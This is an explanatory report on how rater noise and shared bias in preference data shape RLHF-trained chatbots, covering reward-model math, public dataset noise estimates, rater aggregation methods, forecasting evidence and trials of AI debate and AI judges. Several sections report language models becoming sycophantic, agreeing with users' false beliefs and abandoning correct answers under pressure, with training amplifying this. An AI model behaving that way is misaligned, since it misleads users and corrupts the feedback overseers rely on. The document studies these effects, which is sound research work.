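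Even a low overall rate of deference to wrong AI advice can hide errors shared by most of a panel. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts with AI advice estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgment about whether the percentage was above 25% because the AI was wrong. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate among cases where this mistake was possible must be higher. A majority vote would remove nearly all of the 38 mistakes if they were spread thinly over many images, but hardly any if they were concentrated on a few images where the AI misled most of the experts.

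## What training on the ratings does to noise and to bias

Training a chatbot on people's ratings generally weakens the effect of random rating errors on its behaviour, but it can greatly strengthen the effect of errors that raters share.

### Random errors shrink the score gap

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two answers' reward scores into a probability of preference. Rearranging it gives the gap that a reward model should learn if a share p of the labels favour answer A:

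r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 80% of labels favour A over B, the gap between their scores is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If raters then reverse one label in five, regardless of what the answers contain, A's share of the labels becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The first term is the labels for A that were recorded correctly, and the second is the labels for B that were reversed. The gap falls to 0.75, but A still scores higher.

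More generally, if a share ε of labels flip at random, then

new share − 0.5 = (1 − 2ε) × (old share − 0.5)

With a flip rate of ε = 0.2, every preference moves 40% of the way towards an even split, but none reaches it. Given enough labels, the order of the answers stays the same at any flip rate below one half. However, the smaller gaps between answers train the chatbot less strongly towards the better one.

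Random flips do more damage when there are few labels. The next table shows how many labels are needed for A's lead over an even split to be twice its standard error.

| Labels favouring A without flips | With 20% flipped | Score gap | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 falls to 0.75 | 7 rises to 27 |
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 falls to 0.24 | 96 rises to 274 |
| 52% | 51.2% | 0.08 falls to 0.05 | about 2,500 rises to about 6,900 |

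Developers rarely collect even seven labels for one pair. A reward model can compensate by learning from many similar pairs, but it may still learn the wrong order when the two outputs are nearly tied.

Label flips that depend on the output can reverse the ranking of two answers, however many labels are collected. Suppose 60% of raters would prefer a short, accurate answer if they read carefully, and 40% would prefer a long one. Skimming makes the long answer look better, so 30% of the first group and 5% of the second record the wrong choice. Exactly 20% of all labels are wrong, as before, but the short answer's share falls to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 44%. Skimming has produced an error that raters share, so the reward model will score the long answer higher.

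Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, deliberately flipped labels in three datasets and trained reward models on them. Models trained with their method, which is designed to ignore suspicious labels, explained less of the variation in the unflipped test labels as the flip rate rose from 5% to 20%. The share explained fell from 0.376 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, the smallest dataset, but by less than 0.02 on the two larger ones. This is consistent with noise doing the most harm when data are scarce, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

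Some of the lost accuracy may be harmless. A model that learned perfectly from labels with 20% random flips would predict 0.8 for every good answer and 0.2 for every bad one. Its mean squared error against the true labels would be 0.04, even though it would rank every good answer above every bad one.

### How a small leaning grows

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example of how a small bias shared by the raters enters the reward scores. Two answers, A and B, are equally good, but the bias leads raters to prefer A 53% of the time instead of 50%. The reward model then learns to score A higher than B by ln(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12.

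The standard error of A's share is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 labels, so 53% could be luck. It falls to about 0.16 points with 100,000 labels, and the reward model will learn the leaning toward A quite precisely.

The next stage trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. To see what this does to a gap of 0.12, imagine a chatbot that can give only answers A and B to a prompt. It originally gives A with probability q₀, and training chooses a new probability q. If the penalty has strength λ and uses the standard measure of departure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, training maximises

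q × r(A) + (1 − q) × r(B) − λ × [q ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

The first two terms are the expected reward, and the bracket is zero when q = q₀ and grows as q moves away. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to q is zero:

r(A) − r(B) − λ × [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(q₀/(1 − q₀))] = 0

Rearranging gives

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(gap/λ)

With a gap of 0.12, the result depends heavily on the penalty:

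| Penalty strength λ | Odds of A multiplied by | A's share if it was 50% | A's share if it was 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% | 55% |

At a penalty strength of 1, a chatbot that started with no preference would favour A by 53 to 47, just as the raters did. With weaker penalties, it favours A far more than they did. Training amplifies genuine preferences in the same way. At a strength of 0.1, an 80% preference multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by about a million. A small leaning therefore matters most when raters would otherwise find the answers about equally good.

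The calculation assumes that the reward model fits the labels for this pair exactly. But one model has to fit many thousands of pairs at once, so it may smooth a leaning away or apply it where the raters didn't. The calculation also assumes that training reaches the optimum. In one experiment, Pan and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.001 and stopped after 20 steps to avoid over-optimising. With a gap of 0.12, that penalty would multiply the odds by about 10⁵² at the optimum, which no real training run would approach.

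Finally, a real chatbot can give countless answers. The formula still gives the relative odds of any two answers, but how often the chatbot shows a favoured trait depends on the scores of all the possible answers.

### Sycophancy in preference data

The best-documented example of this process is sycophancy, especially agreement with users who are wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in HH-RLHF, a public set of preference labels from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. They then used these features to predict which answer the rater had preferred.

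Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which responses raters preferred, although raters also favoured truthful answers. A single feature changed the probability that raters preferred a response by up to about six percentage points. A shift from 50% to 56% would create a score gap of 0.24, twice the gap in the example.

Sharma and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to choose between an answer that corrected a user's misconception and one that convincingly endorsed it. Five people without internet access judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. This suggests that adding similar raters might not help with the hardest misconceptions.

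Optimising answers against a reward model trained partly on such labels had mixed effects. Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes during training. But when the researchers had an earlier model write up to 32 answers and kept the highest-scoring one, this became less common.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when optimisation should increase sycophancy. When a user states a false belief, the chatbot can either agree or correct the user. Under the same idealisations as before, training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of e^(r/λ) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the corrections. The effect is small if the original model almost always agrees or almost never does, because training then has few answers of one kind to work with.

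This amounts to comparing the two groups' average scores when the penalty is strong, but a few very high scores can dominate when it is weak. Suppose the original model agrees half the time, every correction scores 1, and nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 while the tenth scores 3. With a penalty of strength 2, training reduces agreement to 45%, because corrections score higher on average. With a penalty of strength 0.5, training raises agreement to 85%, because the chatbot learns to produce the rare answer that scores 3. A test with mild optimisation can therefore miss a fault that appears under stronger optimisation.

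Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap in average scores between agreeing answers and corrections back to the raters. The gap depends on the average of ln(p/(1 − p)) over pairs containing one of each, where p is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. This average can favor a different kind of answer than the overall vote does. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, where agreeing would be plainly dangerous. Agreeing answers get 54% of the votes, but the average is about −0.09, so corrections get higher scores on average.

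Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers. A developer could test this by giving the same answers to raters who did not write the prompts.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers took questions where a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's reply. For each, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

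This is good evidence that the direction of the score gap predicts what optimisation will do. It is weaker evidence about raters, because the experiment measured the reward models' scores and not the labels used to train those models.

### Leanings the raters didn't have

A reward model can add its own bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models.

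Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. People slightly disliked these features, while the model favoured them. The features differed, however:

- The reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the pairs that tested list formatting. In a sample of their training data, raters had picked the formatted answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, so the models probably learned this leaning from the labels.
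- On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs. Raters had picked the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time in the training data, so the models may have exaggerated a slight leaning.
- On sycophancy, people picked the more flattering answer about half the time and the reward models slightly less often. Language models acting as judges picked it about 75–85% of the time.

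The people who judged the test pairs weren't the ones who had labelled the training data, so some of the apparent difference between people and reward models could come from using two groups of raters. A developer can avoid this by having the original raters judge the test pairs. If they show the same leaning as the reward model, the model's leaning probably came from their labels. If they don't, retraining the raters is unlikely to help.

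A chatbot can also become more sycophantic even when the labels show no visible leaning towards agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3, an open language model with published training data. One stage of its training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The chatbot abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user 12% of the time before this stage and 32% of the time afterwards.

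The pairs themselves did not appear to favor agreeing with the user. An AI judge found that 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time.

The sycophancy seems to have come from the models that wrote the answers. In about half the data, the preferred answer always came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to pressure. When the researchers trained a chatbot on this half alone, its sycophancy rate was 35% with the original labels and 0.6% with the labels swapped. Across 15 pairs of source models, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained chatbot's rate.

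Nobody rated these answers, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about human panels. But if raters reliably preferred one model's answers for good reasons, training might pass on that model's faults too. Checking each label for favouritism towards agreement might not reveal this.

Preference labels aren't the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of five model families at different stages of training. Before they were trained to act as assistants, the models tended to follow a claim included with the question, and they gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's.

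Most of these early models, however, kept a correct answer when the user replied only, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every later version gave up correct answers more often. In the Tülu 3 family, the effect was largest after the model was trained to imitate example answers, and training on preference pairs with DPO then reduced it. In OLMo 2, the effect grew at each stage.

These were fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the pattern may differ in larger ones. Still, a chatbot's sycophancy isn't enough to show that its raters were biased.

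### The rater-state hypothesis

Sycophancy depends on how an answer relates to the user's views, whereas the shared bias that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose would come from prolonged strain on the raters. Raters under such strain might come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the rating work or from content moderation that the same people do at other times.

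In their simplest model, the average preference shifts by the share of labels made under strain times the shift in those labels. If strain affects 20% of labels and raises the preference for comforting replies in those labels by 15 percentage points, the overall preference rises by three points, as it did from 50% to 53% in the earlier example.

If raters who work together also make similar choices, their bias becomes harder to measure, but its average size doesn't change. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters estimate the bias only as precisely as about 48 independent raters would.

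The hypothesis makes five predictions.

| Prediction | What is needed to test it |
|---|---|
| Raters increasingly prefer unconditional validation as their exposure to distressing content grows | Individual raters' choices and work histories, which companies hold |
| Trained models validate users most on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and little on factual questions | Models' answers on different topics |
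| Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Models with known rating conditions |
| Affected models offer much more validation than advice or referrals on distressing prompts | Models with known rating conditions |
| Affected models are more likely to offer support than a stock refusal on borderline safety prompts, such as mentions of suicidal thoughts | Models with known rating conditions |

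Only the first prediction is directly about the raters. A chatbot could show the patterns described in the others because its developer wanted it to sound warm, or because of instructions added after training. Testing even the first prediction would need a careful comparison, since raters who see more distressing prompts also judge different answers.

There are still no direct data, and the public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from preference rating. The planned pilot will use three versions of Tülu 3 to check whether the proposed measures of emotional style work. It can't show that strain affected raters, and GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons in the model's DPO stage.

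Companies that keep rater identifiers and timestamps could test the hypothesis more directly by checking whether raters' choices drift after periods with more distressing prompts. The hypothesis would be weaker if their choices stayed stable over a session and over months, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions.

### How noisy are public datasets?

Pan and colleagues also estimated how many labels are wrong in five widely used datasets.

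| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 169,809 of 355,456 | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 125,334 of 321,600 | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 5,957 of 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | People | 1,013 of 28,264 | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1,702 of 118,251 | 1.4% |

Pan and colleagues flagged the labels with Cleanlab, an open-source program for finding possible errors in data. Cleanlab typically relies on a classifier that predicts each label after training on other parts of the dataset. It flags a recorded label if the classifier confidently predicts a different one. Pan and colleagues give few details of how they ran Cleanlab, and they counted every flagged label as noise.

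Many of the 39% of labels flagged in HH-RLHF are probably not random mistakes. If raters had flipped 39% of labels at random, even a perfect model of their true preferences would match only 61% of the recorded labels. Sharma and colleagues correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out labels using 23 features. They used only the part of the dataset about helpfulness, so a 39% rate of random flips across the whole dataset is still possible if that part is much cleaner than the rest, but this is less likely.

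The format of the data may be partly responsible. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers people preferred, while HelpSteer raters scored answers individually. Pan and colleagues' reward models judge one answer at a time. If the classifier behind the flags did the same, the label "rejected" would look wrong on a good answer that lost to a slightly better one, even though the rater had compared the two correctly.

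Flagging unusual labels doesn't show why they are unusual. Suppose 90 of 100 raters prefer a fluent answer that wrongly says ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and a classifier learns to expect this choice. It might then flag all ten labels that favour a short, correct answer. One of those ten raters may have clicked the wrong button, which is noise. Another may be a pharmacist who noticed the error, and whose correct label exposes a bias in the other 90. A third may like short answers, which is a legitimate difference if the labels are supposed to record users' tastes. The classifier can't distinguish these three cases, and it has no basis for flagging the 90 labels that favour the dangerous answer.

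For the same reason, HelpSteer's 3.6% flag rate doesn't show that its labels are accurate. If every rater made the same predictable mistake, a dataset could have no flags. Pan and colleagues nevertheless cite the low rates for HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF to justify treating those labels as the truth in their experiments. They acknowledge that their method may fail when errors are systematic and resemble correct labelling. In the ibuprofen example, discarding the flagged labels would remove the pharmacist's label and make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

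## Choosing a remedy for the error found

Adding raters won't correct a mistake that the whole pool makes. If raters differ only in how generously they score, hiring a specialist is an expensive way to fix the problem. A developer who has run a noise audit and a known-answer test has a separate figure for each kind of error, and can work out what each remedy would do before paying for it.

### Raters who are harsher or more lenient than others

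An anchored scale describes each score or gives an example answer for it, so that a 7 means much the same to everyone. A simpler scale can also help. Switching to true/false reduced level noise in three of the four topics that Kejriwal and colleagues audited. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend practice rounds with feedback before the scores count, though they don't measure how much this helps. Anchors can bias everyone who follows them in the same direction, as when the example answer for a 7 really deserves a 5.

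Another remedy is to ask raters to compare answers instead of scoring them. A rater who marks everything two points too low can still say which of two answers is better, so severity should not affect the comparison. Developers often prefer pairwise labels partly for this reason, but Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found no evidence that pairwise labels are higher quality. They had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers, with two people judging each pair. Each person scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose the better of the same two answers and said how much better it was.

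Agreement was slightly higher for the single scores than for the direct choices, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 against 0.43. The researchers also turned each person's two scores into a preference by checking which was higher, so that a person's severity affected neither format. Kappa was then 0.38 for the scores and 0.40 for the direct choices, still a small difference. But the formats weren't interchangeable, because the preference implied by a person's scores matched that person's direct choice only 60% of the time.

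The study measured agreement, so it can't show which format gave the more accurate labels. The instructions also left "quality" open to interpretation by design. With a narrower question, one format might do better.

A developer can also correct for severity after the ratings are in. In the small worked example, rater B's average was 7 and the overall average was 6, so the obvious correction is to take a point off all B's scores. But B rated only three outputs and may simply have liked those three. A better estimate scales the difference down:

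estimated severity = observed difference × level variance / (level variance + variance of the other noise / m)

where m is the number of outputs the rater judged. The audit put the level variance at 0.167 and the other noise at 2.5. With three outputs, the fraction is 0.167/(0.167 + 0.833), or 17%, so the developer should take only 0.17 points off B's scores. If B had judged 100 comparable outputs and still averaged a point above everyone else, the correction would be 0.87 points. Either way, the correction moves B towards the pool's average, and if the whole pool is too lenient, B will be too.

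### Raters who disagree about particular outputs

Clearer criteria are often the right remedy for pattern noise, at least where a pilot shows that raters understood the task differently. But Kraus and Kroll describe researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who concentrated on getting raters to agree when classifying television programmes by violence. Their strict rules reduced the noise but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a classification that few viewers would accept. A developer who rewrites the criteria should therefore repeat the known-answer test as well as the noise audit.

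Better instructions may also bring only a small gain, since missing context and ambiguous wording accounted for little of the disagreement among the HealthBench physicians. Adding raters will help in cases where better instructions don't.

### Raters who change their minds

Repeat ratings from the same person are a poor substitute for ratings from new people, because they average out only occasion noise. They make sense mainly when nobody else can do the rating, for instance when only one available specialist knows the disease.

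Better working conditions could reduce occasion noise at the source. Kraus and Kroll sensibly advise keeping tasks short, or dividing them into small chunks, because tired people make more mistakes, but they don't estimate how much this helps. A developer could measure the effect by randomly assigning raters to short or long sessions and comparing how much their repeated ratings of the same outputs change.

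### What training and teamwork changed in a forecasting tournament

The best evidence about which interventions reduce which errors comes from forecasting. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) analysed a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people estimated the probabilities of events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for European Union membership by a certain date.

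Their model divides forecasting error into three parts, which they illustrate with a coin. Suppose someone has to estimate the chance that two tosses will both come up heads. Without any clues, the right forecast is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say 0% or 50%, and this variation reflects real information. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will also say 0% or 50%, but that variation is noise. Someone who believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is bias.

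The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The table shows how much each intervention reduced the score relative to the comparison group, and through which part, 30 days before the outcome was known.

| Intervention | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who worked alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
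| Training people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Elite teams, compared with ordinary trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

The training was meant to reduce bias and warned people about overconfidence, confirmation bias and the neglect of base rates, but nearly all its benefit came from reducing noise. Only teamwork clearly reduced bias, with a probability of at least 99% in both comparisons. The organisers had told the teams to guard against groupthink and take opposing arguments seriously. There was only a 73% probability that the elite teams, which consisted of the top 2% of forecasters from the previous year, were less biased than ordinary trained teams.

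These categories don't quite match the ones used for rater panels. "Bias" in the model is a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate change, which corresponds to average bias. If most forecasters misread one event, their shared mistake counts as noise in the model, so the table can't show how much training or teamwork reduced output-specific shared error. Teamwork also makes judgments depend on one another, so a developer who tries it should collect independent ratings before people discuss them.

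A companion paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022), applied the model to methods of combining forecasts. It found that averaging untrained people's probabilities improved their Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but that greater bias and lost information worsened it by about 0.02. The bias arises because probabilities stop at 0 and 1. A forecaster who should say 95% can err much further downwards than upwards, so noise pulls the average towards the middle, however large the crowd. The same could happen when people rate excellent chatbot answers on a ten-point scale, because no rating can exceed 10. In the tournament, leaving out the most extreme forecasts almost eliminated the added bias.

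### Weighting raters by estimated accuracy

The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, tries to get more out of existing ratings by giving accurate raters more say. It doesn't need any reference judgments. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of videos labelled for boredom, engagement and similar states, used it in four steps:

1. Use everyone's labels to choose a provisional answer for each item. A simple choice is the majority's label.
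2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional answers to estimate that rater's error rates.
3. Work out the most likely answer for each item again, taking those error rates into account.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

In a simple version for yes-or-no labels, a rater who matches a fraction *a* of the provisional answers gets a weight of ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). A rater who matches 70% gets a weight of 0.85, and one who matches 96% gets 3.18.

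Dawid–Skene works well when raters differ in skill and make their mistakes independently. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, two of them worse than chance. With three ratings per item, and raters who missed true matches more often than they accepted false ones, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the correct labels, compared with 79.4% for a majority vote. Without the two bad raters, its advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

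The trouble starts when most raters make the same mistake. Suppose three ordinary users and two pharmacists check 100 chatbot answers about drugs. All five correctly judge the 70 straightforward answers. The other 30 are fluent but dangerous, and the pharmacists reject them all. All three users approve 24 of these. Each of the remaining six is approved by two users and rejected by one, and each user rejects two.

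A majority vote wrongly approves 24 answers and correctly rejects the other six. Each user matched the majority on 96 answers and each pharmacist on only 76, so each user gets a weight of 3.18 and each pharmacist 1.15. On each of the six rejected answers, the two users who approved have a combined weight of 6.36, against 5.48 for the third user and both pharmacists, so the method switches all six to "safe".

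| | After the majority vote | After reweighting | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user's accuracy | 96% | 98% | 72% |
| Each pharmacist's accuracy | 76% | 70% | 100% |
| Dangerous answers approved | 24 | 30 | |

Further rounds don't change the result. The method has given the users more weight because they agree with one another, which has made the panel worse than a plain vote. The full version of Dawid–Skene, which estimates separate error rates for safe and dangerous answers, does slightly better. If 50 of the 70 straightforward answers are safe, it keeps the six correct rejections. But it still approves the other 24 dangerous answers and estimates that the pharmacists wrongly reject about a third of safe ones.

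Other work has found the same weakness. In simulations for *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023), a similar method estimated raters' errors less accurately when most raters were unreliable. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that Dawid–Skene can assign high confidence to wrong answers. In Kohli's panel of nine AI judges, Dawid–Skene was 70.7% accurate on the main dataset, below the majority vote's 72.0%, but it was 0.8 percentage points more accurate than the vote on another dataset.

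*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) drops the assumption that judges' errors are independent and models the dependence directly. This could stop ten versions of one opinion from counting as ten independent opinions. Finding out whether that opinion is right still requires outside information.

The straightforward remedy is to estimate each rater's accuracy on questions with known answers. In the drug example, a test with ten of the fluent, dangerous answers would quickly show whose judgments deserved the weight. Satopää and colleagues similarly weighted forecasters by their record on events that had already been decided. Such weighting may not always be necessary, though. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* used 100 human-labelled examples at a time to choose among several voting rules for AI judges, and it chose a plain majority vote on all eight factuality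 datasets.

### Giving raters a question they can answer

If raters share an error because they lack knowledge or because the task hides the fault, the developer has to give them the missing knowledge or change what they judge.

One way to reduce an error that raters share is to split the judgment into parts. Suppose a chatbot answer makes ten claims, one of them false, and only 30% of raters notice it when they judge the whole answer. A majority vote will usually pass the answer. If raters instead check single claims against a source, 80% of them might spot the false one. The remaining errors on that claim are then noise, which a majority vote can reduce. If the raters err independently, a majority vote of three will catch the false claim about 90% of the time.

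Splitting an answer into claims produces more false alarms. If one rater per claim wrongly flags 5% of true claims, 40% of correct answers with ten claims will have at least one flag. A majority vote of three raters per claim reduces this to 7%, if their mistakes are independent. The developer should also combine the verdicts on the claims by a fixed rule, because people may pass a mostly correct answer despite a known error, as *Averaging Bias* suggested. Splitting does not help when raters lack the knowledge to check a claim, or when the fault is an omission.

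Another inexpensive change is to record each rater's view before showing them the AI's. A developer can then count how many people abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's, and can take a majority vote of the original judgments. The accuracy of that vote depends on how well people can judge the question unaided. Recording first views doesn't make people resist bad advice, though. Recchia and colleagues collected initial estimates from their participants, who still finished slightly less accurate than the AI adviser.

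Expert review brings in knowledge that the pool doesn't have. Experts still make errors, though. Pairs of physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of the AI health answers they judged, so important cases need more than one expert. Expert review helps only if the experts' standard is the right reference, which was open to question for the DICES safety ratings.

AI-written critiques are cheaper, but their results are mixed. In the study by McAleese and colleagues, they helped people find serious problems. GPT-4's guidance for checking its own advice, however, didn't make people more accurate. Before relying on critiques, a developer should plant faults in some answers and measure, with and without critiques, how many of those faults raters catch and how many sound answers they reject.

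### Trials of AI debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. The hope is that the system arguing for the true answer can show that the other is wrong, which would give raters information they couldn't have found themselves.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent trial, with 507 participants across five human experiments. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

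For comparison, other participants questioned a single AI "consultant" that argued for one statement, and that statement was false half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar comparison using claims about COVID-19.

| Study | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | Single consultant | 61.4% | 60.0% |
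| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a weighted vote by several people | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate beat the consultant in both studies, but the size of the benefit in the newer one is uncertain. People in the debate group began at 41% accuracy, well below the 50% that guessing would give. If the debate had only shaken their confidence and left them guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before and 53 after, and in a group that small a final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but the p-value for that rise was 1.0,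 which is no evidence of an effect.

The consultant is also a weak baseline. Anyone who always believed it would be right half the time, whereas a real chatbot usually gives the answer it rates as most likely. Recchia and colleagues note that people advised by an AI that chooses its own side are hard to beat reliably. In their first experiment, reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. A developer should therefore compare debate with accepting the AI's answer. If the AI alone is right 90% of the time, a debate that leaves people 70% accurate is useful only for finding some of the 10% it gets wrong.

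AI judges benefited less consistently than people. In one setting, reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (a drop that could be due to chance). No method of combining several AI judges significantly improved their accuracy. When similar judges deliberated, a lone correct judge abandoned the right answer more often than a lone incorrect judge adopted it. In more varied panels, the opposite was true.

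### Debate when people are wrong on unknown questions

Even a well-run debate depends on people answering some questions correctly. In 2025, Geoffrey Irving, who helped introduce AI debate in 2018, proposed a way to account for systematic errors in their answers. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones.

One AI system, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Their arguments rest on many smaller questions that people answer. Under the rejection rule, Bob chooses a way of singling out questions where the human answer might be wrong, and may replace those answers with anything. Bob may single out at most a fraction ε of questions. If both systems are good enough, Alice will win exactly when there is an argument for the statement that holds up against any replacements Bob is allowed to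 make.

Suppose Alice argues that a chatbot's advice about a drug is safe, and her case rests entirely on one person's reading of one clinical trial. Bob can replace that reading and win. If four separate lines of evidence each establish that the advice is safe, Bob has to defeat all four without exceeding the limit on replacements. The rule therefore favours arguments that don't depend on any small set of human judgments. Asking more people to judge the trial wouldn't provide this protection, because they might all misread it in the same way.

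Bob can't write down a verdict for every possible question in advance, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy whether it would reject each question. Testing the copy on a random sample of questions shows whether it stays within the limit.

The measured error rate depends on which questions are sampled. People may be right about 99.9% of the questions they normally meet and wrong about the other 0.1%, and trained debaters could learn to steer every argument to that 0.1%. Irving says that measuring errors on ordinary questions therefore doesn't guarantee safety. Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people's error rate on those questions is low.

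Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objected that experiments can't establish ε if many questions have no known answers to check people against. Irving replied that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on larger teams with more expertise and time, which gives some idea of the error rate if the distribution of questions is known. The alternative, which Irving conceded isn't very good, is to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it a little.

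The first reply amounts to a demanding known-answer test. To be 95% confident that people are wrong on less than 1% of questions, a developer would need about 300 checks without a single error, and specialists who don't share the mistakes they are looking for. The second reply establishes how much error the procedure can tolerate while remaining useful, but people could still be making more errors than that.

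The rule may also leave Alice too little to work with. Questions about warfarin are a tiny fraction of all questions, so if Bob can choose what to reject after hearing the topic, he could reject every human answer about warfarin. Alice then couldn't prove anything about the drug, true or false.

### AI judges as replacement raters

A language model can rate thousands of outputs for less than a small human panel costs, and it doesn't get tired. It may also have very little occasion noise. In September 2026, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* had two small models score 300 answers three times each on a 100-point scale.

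| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% of answers | 92.3% of answers |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average amount above the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |

Asking either model a hundred times would give almost the same scores each time. Subtracting 23 points from LLaMA's scores would remove its average bias, but the correlation would still be 0.275, because its ranking of the answers also differed from people's. These figures show that repeatable scores can still be wrong, but they don't describe the best AI judges available now, because both models are small and old by current standards and the answers came from an even weaker model.

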